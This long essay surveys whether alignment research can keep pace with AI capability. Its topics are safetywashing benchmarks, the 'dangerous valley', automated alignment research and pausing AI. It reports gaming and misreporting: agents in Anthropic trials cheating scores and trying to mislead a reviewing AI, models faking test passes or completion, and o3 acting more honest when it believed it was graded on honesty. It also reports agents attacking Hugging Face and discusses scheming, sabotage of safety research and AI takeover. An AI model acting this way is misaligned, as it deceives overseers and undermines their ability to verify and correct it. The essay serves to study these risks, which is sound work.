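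The definitions also lead to different priorities. Someone who worries about misinformation will want models to make up fewer facts, but someone who worries about an AI takeover may see that improvement as a danger, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world and its own situation could scheme more effectively. Jha and colleagues propose measuring how often work to reduce made-up facts also increases abilities useful for scheming. Until somebody does this, we can only guess how large the conflict is. Some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, helps under every definition.

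In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how capability relates to safety instead of arguing about definitions. They scored 26 chat models on 12 general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used a standard statistical method to find the single weighted average of those scores that best separated the models, and used it as each model's capability score. This average accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores. Finally, they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on tests that the field treats as measures of safety.

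They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* models without ties is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both tests except that the last two have swapped places, Σ*d*² is 2 and *ρ* is 0.9, or 90 per cent. If the order is exactly reversed, *ρ* is −100 per cent. For comparison, two general capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other.

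| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions, used in oversight research | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resists an automated attack on its safeguards | −28% |
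| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly measured general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as safety progress, which they call *safetywashing*. For example, a bias test called BBQ includes some unambiguous questions only for comparison. Scores on those questions had a correlation of 77 per cent with capability, but Google DeepMind presented them as safety results.

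Results on ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI support the gloomier prediction about alignment. More capable models scored higher on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of what people consider right, but behaved somewhat worse in MACHIAVELLI's games, so better moral knowledge did not lead to better behavior. Sycophancy also grew with capability, so a researcher working only on small models would have underestimated it.

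A test can sometimes mix up alignment and capability because of how its score is calculated. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, adds an error for misplaced confidence to a second quantity that shrinks as answers become more accurate. If one model is right 90 per cent of the time but always claims to be certain, its score is 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. If another is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence, its score is 0² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident model gets the better score. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20 per cent for a measure that left out the second quantity.

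These correlations do not show what caused the higher scores. Companies that can afford larger models can also afford more safety training, which would link the two even if capability did nothing for safety. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because TruthfulQA scores still had a 70 per cent correlation with capability among models that had not yet had chat training. A safety property that improves with capability may still be important, but it leaves safety researchers less to do, since ordinary progress will probably improve it without them.

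The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the pattern can change. Researchers designed one test, ANLI, to fool the best language models of its time. It may once have measured something distinct from general ability, but by 2024 it mostly tracked it. A measure that tracks general ability can also stop doing so. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made up more facts than its earlier GPT-4.5 on a test called PersonQA, although training had made them strong at mathematics. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers recheck old benchmarks as training methods change.

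Even a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark measures alignment, because the benchmark could instead measure how well a model predicts what the testers want. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 looked more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena to measure general ability, while Ren and colleagues found that it was also used as an alignment benchmark, so the same votes can be used to support claims about either capability or alignment.

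### When poor alignment slows capability

Capability research may also need alignment. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, estimate how fast the resources behind AI are growing. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make it go about three times as far. Multiplied together, these give about an 11-fold increase a year, which they round down to tenfold. Growth could be faster if AI systems improve their successors, but frictions could slow it, and it is unclear by how much.

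Poor alignment could be one such friction. A company cannot safely leave experiments to an AI that falsifies results to please a grader, so people have to check its work. Suppose a research project takes 80 days of work and 20 days of checking. If AI does the work ten times as fast but people still do the checking, the project takes 28 days, and progress is 3.6 times as fast. If the AI becomes trustworthy enough to need only 5 days of checking, the project takes 13 days, and progress is 7.7 times as fast. The alignment research behind that improvement would have more than doubled the speed of capability research.

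The delay from checking work protects people only if companies do the checking. A company in a hurry might skip it and build the next model on work that nobody has verified. Better alignment would mainly make that company's results safer and more reliable. It would add little speed, because the company was already skipping the checks, whereas a careful company could move faster because it would need to check less.

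### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues describe how partial success at alignment could cause harm even if it did not speed up capability. A developer will not release a system that is likely to ruin the company. If alignment research makes the system somewhat safer, releasing it may become worthwhile for the developer while still being too risky for everyone else. They call this intermediate range of safety a dangerous valley.

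Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion and bring society as a whole $50 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion, which is everything it has, and would cost society $10 trillion. The expected results are then:

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$10 billion | −$1,950 billion | No |
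| 5% | +$5 billion | −$450 billion | Yes |
| 0.2% | +$9.8 billion | +$30 billion | Yes |

With these numbers, the developer releases the system once the chance of catastrophe falls below 10 per cent, but society benefits only if the chance is below 0.5 per cent. If researchers cut the chance from 20 to 5 per cent, the developer releases it, and society ends up $450 billion worse off than if the system had stayed switched off.

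The best reply is that the valley exists only if the developer would otherwise have held the system back. A developer that underestimates the danger, or fears that a rival will release first, might release the system even at a 20 per cent risk. Alignment work that lowered the risk to 5 per cent would then save society an expected $1.5 trillion. Further alignment work also helps once a system is in the valley, because the developer will release it anyway. Whether the valley is a serious problem depends on how cautious developers are, and competition makes them less likely to wait.

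Governments can also narrow the valley. Guest and colleagues suggest letting a regulator block releases that are too risky for society. They also suggest that developers agree in advance to share extremely large profits, which would make risky releases less attractive. Making developers pay for the damage would help less than it seems, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

### Postponed failures

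The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical argument against safety work in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her is a bad idea. They argue that safety measures may do the same for AI.

The argument has four premises. AI will certainly fail at some point, meaning that it will directly kill at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be. Safety measures make AI more powerful when it first fails. And people should not do things they expect to make the outcome worse. The argument does not apply to aircraft maintenance checklists, because they do not make aircraft steadily more dangerous.

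Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures could become good enough to prevent the failure altogether. Safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and the last steps towards perfection are the hardest, as when a dart player aims at an ever smaller bullseye, whereas causing damage doesn't require such precision. AI might improve safety and destructive power equally, but the balance between them would fluctuate, and one bad period late on could be enough for a catastrophe. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't show that a catastrophe is certain.

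A better reply is to count all the harm rather than only the first failure. Say an early failure does 1 unit of harm and a late one does 1,000. Let *r* be the chance of the late failure if the early one happens, and *q* the chance of the late failure if safety measures prevent the early one. Expected harm is 1 + 1,000*r* without the safety measures and 1,000*q* with them. The safety measures are therefore worthwhile if

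*q* < *r* + 0.001.

If people learn nothing from the early failure and the safety measures don't affect the late one, *q* equals *r* and preventing the early failure reduces expected harm by one unit. If the early failure would frighten people into cutting the risk of the late one from 50 to 30 per cent, preventing it raises expected harm from 301 to 500. But if the safety work also lowered the later risk to 20 per cent, expected harm would fall to 200. So the argument holds only if an early disaster would protect people better than safety research does.

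This is a problem for Cappelen and colleagues, who argue elsewhere that people and institutions may learn too slowly from failures to keep up with AI. If so, an early failure would do little to prevent a later one. The climber would break an ankle, recover and start up the same cliff again. They think the same reasoning applies to each new climb, but that reasoning still assumes that falling early makes the climber less likely to die in the end.

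The third premise also assumes that developers use the extra time to build more powerful systems. If they held capability steady, safety measures would delay the failure without making it worse. Cappelen and colleagues are open to bans on some AI research, which would directly limit the growth in power. They also accept that some measures both prevent failures and make them less severe, just as handles on a cliff can keep a climber from falling and give them something to grab on the way down. The ability to withdraw a model after release is one such measure.

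### Hidden warning shots

A smaller failure can be useful if it teaches people something and does little harm. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been lucky with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, whose hostility did little harm but made many people aware of misalignment. Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to make Sydney less obviously misaligned, but this might have hidden the symptoms without providing a method that would work on much stronger systems. The public might then have assumed that the companies had solved the problem.

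Warnings do not always change behaviour, though. In 2016, Microsoft took down an earlier chatbot, Tay, after internet trolls got it to post abuse. Seven years later, the company released Sydney, which failed in a different way. Tay's failure had not made Microsoft cautious enough to avoid a second embarrassment.

Researchers can also produce warnings without releasing a badly aligned product to the public. They can train a model to show a dangerous failure in the laboratory, which Guest and colleagues compare to an experiment in a test tube, or they can test a model before its safety training and publish the results. Such demonstrations may persuade fewer people than a real incident, because sceptics can say that the researchers arranged them. Sceptics can say this even of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. But their objection is a reason to publish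 failures more openly, and hardly a reason to leave products misaligned in the hope that customers will notice.

### Safer products in a more dangerous world

Nielsen makes a stronger case against much of today's alignment work, because his argument holds even if that work succeeds. If AI companies can build superintelligence that does what customers and governments want, their products become easier to sell, so more money and talent flow into making them more powerful. The knowledge that lets an AI design a medicine may also let it design a virus, and somebody will build or modify a system that won't refuse to design one.

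Removing safeguards is much cheaper than building a model. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic viruses. Nielsen thinks the deeper reason for this imbalance is that understanding the world is a clear goal that can be tested against reality, while people have to keep negotiating which uses of that understanding to allow. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer, who needs strong arms but would eventually become slower by training nothing else.

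He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

The best reply is that if companies would build superintelligence almost as soon without these researchers, alignment work adds little to the danger of misuse and greatly reduces the danger that the AI itself will turn against people. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT suggests the speed-up is small. Nielsen's conclusion holds only if the speed-up is much larger or keeping AI under control has very little benefit. He grants that control may be helpful, so most of the disagreement is about the size of the speed-up, which nobody has measured well. It may have grown since 2023, now that companies depend on AI agents they can trust with long tasks.

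A second reply is that institutions adapt. Nielsen acknowledges that someone in 5000 BCE might have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet people developed law and democracy. He answers that AI may increase this power much faster than governments can respond. The slow repair of software flaws in 2026 supports that point.

His advice applies even if the speed-up was small. He asks researchers to consider whether their work mainly makes AI companies more powerful or builds defences and better government elsewhere. Guest and colleagues give similar advice for a different reason. They argue that companies will pay for alignment that makes products more useful, so governments and charities should fund the kind that mainly reduces risk, such as detecting deception or unusual behaviour. They admit that experts disagree about which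 projects qualify. In 2023, for example, a team that had found a way for models to handle longer texts said its advance was made possible by research into models' inner workings, which had looked like a safe choice.

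## Can AI help solve alignment before it becomes too dangerous to use?

If too few people do the alignment research that mainly reduces risk, AI systems might do it instead, an approach researchers call *automated alignment research*. Karnofsky's plan to protect the world with many copies of a human-level AI relies on this approach, and Anthropic has begun to try it. Alignment would benefit directly from growing capability, but people would be relying on AI they do not yet fully trust to make later AI trustworthy.

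### How the plan works

The first AI in the plan would be about as able as a human expert. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out the steps before criticising them:

1. Developers build an AI that can do practical alignment research, such as running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that it is not *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
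2. Many copies of this AI look for ways to align a slightly more capable successor.
3. People check the results and estimate how likely the successor is to be scheming.
4. If the risk is low enough, developers put the successor to work on aligning the next generation.

People do less with each round. At first they choose the questions and judge the evidence, but later they act more like a foundation that funds research and reads the results.

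The main attraction of using AI to solve alignment is the amount of work it could do. A blog post called *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* defends the plan against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the post's example, 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 years of research in one year.

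Each generation of AI would only have to align a somewhat more capable successor. An AI that developers can trust with a 12-month research project might build one they can trust with a 24-month project. It could run many copies of itself to grade a single long project. It could also give the new AI hard forecasting problems from the past and withhold the answers.

### Strong enough to help, safe enough to use

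The plan needs a range of capability in which AI is strong enough to do useful alignment research and still safe enough to use. Greenblatt is fairly hopeful that such a range exists. He accepts that an AI able to take over all safety research could probably seize power if it were misaligned. But he hopes developers can align an AI that is only just capable enough for the job, even though they could not directly align one far more capable than any human.

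Greenblatt also requires less alignment than his critics do. The AI must reliably try to do what its developers intend, even on research they cannot easily check, but it does not have to share every human value. Before developers have such an AI, weaker ones could do part of the work under close supervision, even if they were misaligned.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing over alignment research to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires. Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to supervise, and they might still work more than 30 times as fast as people. They would not have to be perfect if they could improve the alignment and judgement of their successors.

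If each generation of AI passes on 80 per cent of its misalignment to the next, about a tenth remains after ten generations. If each generation instead increases the misalignment by 20 per cent, it grows about sixfold over the same period. Redwood Research calls the favourable starting conditions a "Basin of Good Deference", and estimates that AIs starting there would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. But it is unsure whether such a basin exists or how hard it would be to reach, and it warns that a rushed handover would be very dangerous.

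Many small increases in capability can still add up to one too large for people to supervise. The post adopts the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's answer, that supervision grows along with capability. More capable AIs do work that is harder to check, but they can also put more effort into checking.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a human-level AI could not solve alignment. In their view, people would need an AI "smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses", and they could not trust it until somebody had solved alignment. A commenter compared alignment to digging through sand that may lie over bedrock. A large workforce can shovel the sand, but more human-level workers will not help if the remaining problems need a breakthrough beyond human ability.

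One of Greenblatt's critics argues that an AI able to solve alignment would inevitably discover its own misalignment. It would spend the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AI systems. It would also have to reconcile conflicting instructions, and that skill would help it work out its own conflicting goals. If those goals differed at all from its developers' goals, it could get more of what it wanted by seizing power. On this view, making an AI somewhat better aligned does not make it any safer. The critic adds that companies in a race would rush through any range of capability in which AI could safely help.

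Greenblatt asked why the critic assumed that the AI would have misaligned goals. The critic answered that if developers could build a powerful AI without such goals, they would not need its help with alignment. That answer works only if aligning a human-level AI takes roughly the same knowledge as aligning a superintelligence. The critic believes it does, Greenblatt disagrees, and the question remains unsettled. It is less doubtful that weaker AIs can help, since imperfectly aligned models already do some useful alignment research under supervision. The dispute is about whether an AI that can do the research without people checking it would also be safe to use.

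### Twenty years of research in three weeks

Greenblatt tried to estimate whether alignment research could keep up. He imagined a company that spends 5 per cent of its resources on preventing an AI takeover, beyond whatever safety work helps its products anyway. The company first has to align an AI to which it can hand over safety research. Greenblatt guessed that it would have about a 70 per cent chance of failing at this if it used these resources as he expects companies to, but only about a 25 per cent chance if it used them well. He later thought that one of the figures behind the 70 per cent was too pessimistic.

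If the company succeeds, the aligned AIs must then keep their successors aligned as capability rapidly increases. Greenblatt guessed that they would manage this if more than 100,000 agents, working in parallel, each did the equivalent of 20 years of research before AI became three standard deviations more capable. A standard deviation measures spread, here presumably in human ability. The years have to be *serial*, meaning one after another, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and adding more agents cannot replace that time.

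Better researchers also get more done, which Greenblatt counted as extra speed:

| AI researchers | Effective speed compared with people | Research each agent does in a month |
|---|---|---|
| First trusted generation | 40 times | 3 years |
| One standard deviation more capable | About 120 times | 10 years |
| Two standard deviations more capable | About 400 times | 33 years |

At the first generation's speed, 20 years of research would take six months. Greenblatt thought there was about a 65 per cent chance that capability would rise by three standard deviations before the six months were up, leaving the research unfinished. But if the researchers improve as they work, they would finish in time as long as the rise took more than about three weeks. He therefore put the chance of success at this stage at perhaps 80 per cent.

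Greenblatt called the threshold of 20 years, which comes to 2 million years of work in total, a stupid guess. Another commenter pointed out that he had earlier spoken of a million AIs working for 100 years each, which is 50 times as much work. Greenblatt replied that a difference of this size was within his margin of error. But the difference matters a great deal to the result, because if the job took 100 serial years, the rise in capability would have to last about three months, and on Greenblatt's own figures it could easily be quicker.

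The critic who doubts that the range exists rejects the assumptions behind the calculation. The critic is about 70 per cent confident that any workforce with enough brainpower to solve alignment could also defeat humanity, whether it consists of 100,000 agents working for 20 years or 10,000 working for 500. The critic also thinks that spending 5 per cent of a company's resources on alignment cannot keep it level with capability if alignment is at least as hard. Greenblatt's estimate relies on the idea that a shortage of computing power holds back capability research more than alignment research, so cheap AI labour helps alignment more. The critic replies that this advantage would have to be enormous to make up for so small a budget.

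The time available also depends on how fast AI can improve itself. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt and the host debate whether human-level AI could lead to tens of billions of superintelligences within about a year. The host has long been sceptical because he expects shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow progress. If he is right, the AI researchers would probably have far longer than three weeks.

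Greenblatt's calculation is therefore mainly an argument that time need not be what limits developers once they have an AI they can trust. By his estimates, the company is more likely to fail before it has such an AI.

### No time for an AI scientist

Barak supports using AI for safety research, but in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he rejects the idea that companies can build an "AI scientist", have it solve alignment and only then release powerful AI. Because AI's abilities improve unevenly and many companies compete to use them, he expects AI to be widely used for work in which mistakes are dangerous before it can do everything a safety researcher does. Events in 2026 support his view, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while Anthropic was still testing whether its models could do alignment research.

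Barak also doubts that a single insight will make AI safe. He expects safety to depend on several layers of defence, some of which people must build in advance. New methods also take time to spread. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. An AI working as a scientist would also need to browse the web and install other people's software, which would give attackers ways to manipulate it.

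Barak wants companies to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety throughout, rather than using AI for safety first and products later. Greenblatt's imaginary company also devotes a fixed share, so the two proposals differ less than they seem to. Barak's objections are strong against a plan that waits for one AI to solve alignment, but weaker against gradual automation, in which developers use the findings of each generation of AI as they arrive.

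### Why checking is the hard step

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a programmer can run new code to see whether it works. But as Yudkowsky warned, nobody can safely test a powerful AI's alignment by trial and error. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply for the powerful AI.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that people make systematic mistakes in such judgements. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 had exposed the error. In alignment, people might discover a similar error only after developers had released a misaligned AI.

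AIs that do alignment research may make mistakes that are especially hard to find. If training rewards work that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. AIs also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being studied that it is in a test. AIs can also produce far more research than anyone has time to read.

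Current models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of attempts. People can usually catch this today, but it will be harder to tell a real solution from a convincing excuse in alignment research, where many questions may have no good answer.

Even correct papers can mislead people who combine their results wrongly. Suppose developers think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then each report a test that found no sign of scheming. Each test would catch a schemer half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong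 and the tests would miss any schemer. The chance of scheming is then about 9 per cent, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it. Copies of one AI share their training and their blind spots, so their papers are likely to have this problem.

These errors can all happen without bad intentions, but a misaligned AI doing the research could also slant the work on purpose. It could choose tests that it expects its successor to pass, give up early on promising methods, or hide changes in the successor that people would not understand. Other AIs may not catch this. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces a test called HackBench and finds that current research agents are not good enough at locating the cheating in a piece of work.

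A commenter asked why alignment research should suffer more than capability research, which will also need good judgement on questions that are hard to check. Greenblatt answered that capability researchers get better feedback. A mistake in their work usually produces a model that does worse on tests, while a mistake in alignment research can produce a model that does better, as with o3's apparent honesty.

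The post defending the plan replies that if superintelligences one day build vast structures around the sun, slightly weaker superintelligences will check the engineering, so people will not have to. Those weaker superintelligences must be aligned, which depends on the AIs that trained them, and so on back to the first AI, which people aligned themselves. This makes the problem smaller, but people still have to judge that first AI correctly. A critic of the post objected that Claude still cheats on hour-long programming tasks, and that nobody knows how to oversee research into whether an AI will follow instructions.

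Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train AIs on related questions that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over, or they could break hard judgements into easier parts. Debate takes the second approach, but it works best when a conclusion follows logically from its parts, and it has no good way to combine uncertain findings that share the same weaknesses. Researchers can at least measure progress safely. For example, they could have non-experts use AI to supervise work that experts know how to grade, or ask an AI to redo a finished project that it has never seen.

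### What AI researchers have achieved

Anthropic tried automated alignment research in two large trials in 2026, both on problems with a clear score. In the earlier one, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the gap between the models that training recovered:

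(trained model − weak teacher) / (perfectly taught model − weak teacher).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 per cent with perfect teaching, a strong model that reaches 75 per cent with this teacher scores 0.75, because it has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and scored 0.23 at predicting which chat answers people prefer. The AIs scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They worked a combined 800 hours, far more than two people can work in a week, so the result is better evidence that AI research is cheap than that AIs are more skilful than human researchers.

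The methods did not always work on other tasks or models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and saw no significant improvement. They suspect they adapted it badly, but they also found the AIs tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they were given.

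The AIs also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher altogether. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answers were correct. Limiting how often they could check their score helped only when the limit was very strict. The team was able to catch these tricks and disqualify the results because the problem had known answers.

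Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each team worked on one fault for up to 48 hours and had to improve the model's scores on several tests at once without making it noticeably less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

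Twenty-eight human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the AIs overtook the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the AIs' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the AIs a human idea to start from made no difference. *Aligning Autoresearch*, however, finds that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with ideas when creating a new benchmark. AI may therefore need more help choosing a target than reaching it.

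Chen and colleagues also tried the step the whole plan depends on, having one model align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging, especially as Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours trying to raise the early version's score on the same kind of audit, so the result may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

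The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined reward-seeker might tamper with the scoring.

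### Why alignment may gain less than capability

AI now does much research beyond such trials. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choices held up against the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

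The 26 per cent covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so it doesn't show how much alignment has gained. If a fifth of the research is about alignment and the rest is about capability, the average would be 26 per cent if Claude led 30 per cent of the capability work and 10 per cent of the alignment work. It would also be 26 per cent if Claude led 20 per cent of the capability work and 50 per cent of the alignment work.

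The share of the work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain may be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

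The same AI will probably improve alignment less than capability, because alignment results are harder to check. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The agents in its trials could test hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training and had a score at the end. Chen and colleagues expect more serious failures to appear only when AIs work on their own for days, so testing a remedy may take many long and expensive runs. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. If AI came to improve itself without people, rare cases of misalignment could build up from one generation to the next. The Decoder reports that one of the things Anthropic is least certain about is whether anyone could still solve alignment then.

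## Would slowing AI help alignment catch up?

If AI speeds up alignment research less than it speeds up capability research, people could still give alignment more time by slowing capability down. A *pause* halts the development of more capable AI, while *pacing* only slows it. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies carried on. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a different letter. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that this letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

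### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. Amodei argues that the models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

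The argument rests on four claims:

1. Researchers learn about alignment mainly from models that are capable of the misbehaviour in question.
2. The models of 2023 were too weak for this, and those of 2026 are not.
3. Without a slowdown, AI will become dangerous before researchers have learned what today's models can teach them.
4. What they learn will still hold for the dangerous models.

A pause gives researchers more time only with the models that exist during it. Six months in 2023 would have given them six more months with GPT-4. Every later model would have arrived six months late, so researchers would have had no more time with the models of 2026 than they have now. This supports Amodei's argument, but only for work that needs strong models. Legislators could still have used the six months to write laws, and universities could have trained more alignment researchers. Amodei runs one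 of the companies that would have had to pause, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that today's models are capable of misbehaviour worth studying. Time to study it may be running out. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. It is much less certain that lessons from today's models will carry over to more capable ones. Claude Sonnet 5 successfully helped to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is encouraging, but nobody has tried this on a model that could defeat its overseers.

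There is a further difficulty. Next year's models will be more informative than this year's, so someone could use Amodei's argument against a slowdown in any year. At some point waiting for better specimens has to stop being worth it. The table uses invented figures for a single year of delay that people can use at one of four stages:

| Stage of AI development | Useful lessons from a year of delay | Chance that it is already too late | Expected lessons |
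|---|---|---|---|
| Early chatbots | 1 | 0% | 1.0 |
| First agents | 3 | 0% | 3.0 |
| Agents that deceive and hack | 8 | 5% | 7.6 |
| Agents that could escape control | 12 | 40% | 7.2 |

The best time to slow down is the third stage, even though researchers would learn more in the fourth. Nobody knows the real figures, but three signs would suggest that the third stage has arrived: models show dangerous failures that no researcher set out to produce, researchers have more promising experiments to run on existing models than time to run them, and a remedy that works on one model usually helps with the next. The first sign has certainly appeared. The evidence for the other two is thinner, though far better than it was in 2023.

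### How restraint can stand in for better alignment

Joe Carlsmith counts slowing down among three "security factors" that can keep AI development safe. His *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) introduced all three. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) concentrates on restraint. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

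Restraint can make up for slow safety progress. Suppose AI has a capability of 50 on some scale, and developers know how to keep it safe up to 60. If capability grows by *g* points a year and the safe limit by *s*, AI passes the limit after

(60 − 50) / (*g* − *s*) years.

How much slowing down helps depends on what drives safety progress:

| Growth of capability per year | If the safe limit rises 10 points a year anyway | If the safe limit rises half as fast as capability |
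|---|---|---|
| 20 points | AI passes it after 1 year, at level 70 | After 1 year, at level 70 |
| 15 points | After 2 years, at level 80 | After 1.3 years, at level 70 |
| 12 points | After 5 years, at level 110 | After 1.7 years, at level 70 |
| 10 points | Never | After 2 years, at level 70 |

In the middle column, slowing capability growth from 20 points to 12 gives people five times as long before AI becomes unsafe, and they can safely use much more capable AI in the meantime. In the last column, alignment advances only because capability does, so slowing down postpones the danger by a few months and AI still becomes unsafe at the same capability level.

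The truth probably lies between the columns. Christiano found that many alignment methods began to work only on stronger models, which fits the last column. But researchers also need time, because some discoveries must be made in sequence and serious failures may appear only when agents work for days. A slowdown should therefore help most if companies move people and chips into alignment research while it lasts, which would raise *s* as well as lower *g*.

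Restraint can also make up for poor risk evaluation. If evaluators can measure the safe limit only to within 8 points, a cautious developer has to stop at 52 instead of 60. With better measurement, the developer could go further at the same risk. But knowing when to slow down still requires a rough estimate of how close the limit is. Carlsmith therefore particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", meaning that governments and companies should prepare to slow AI before they have conclusive evidence that they must.

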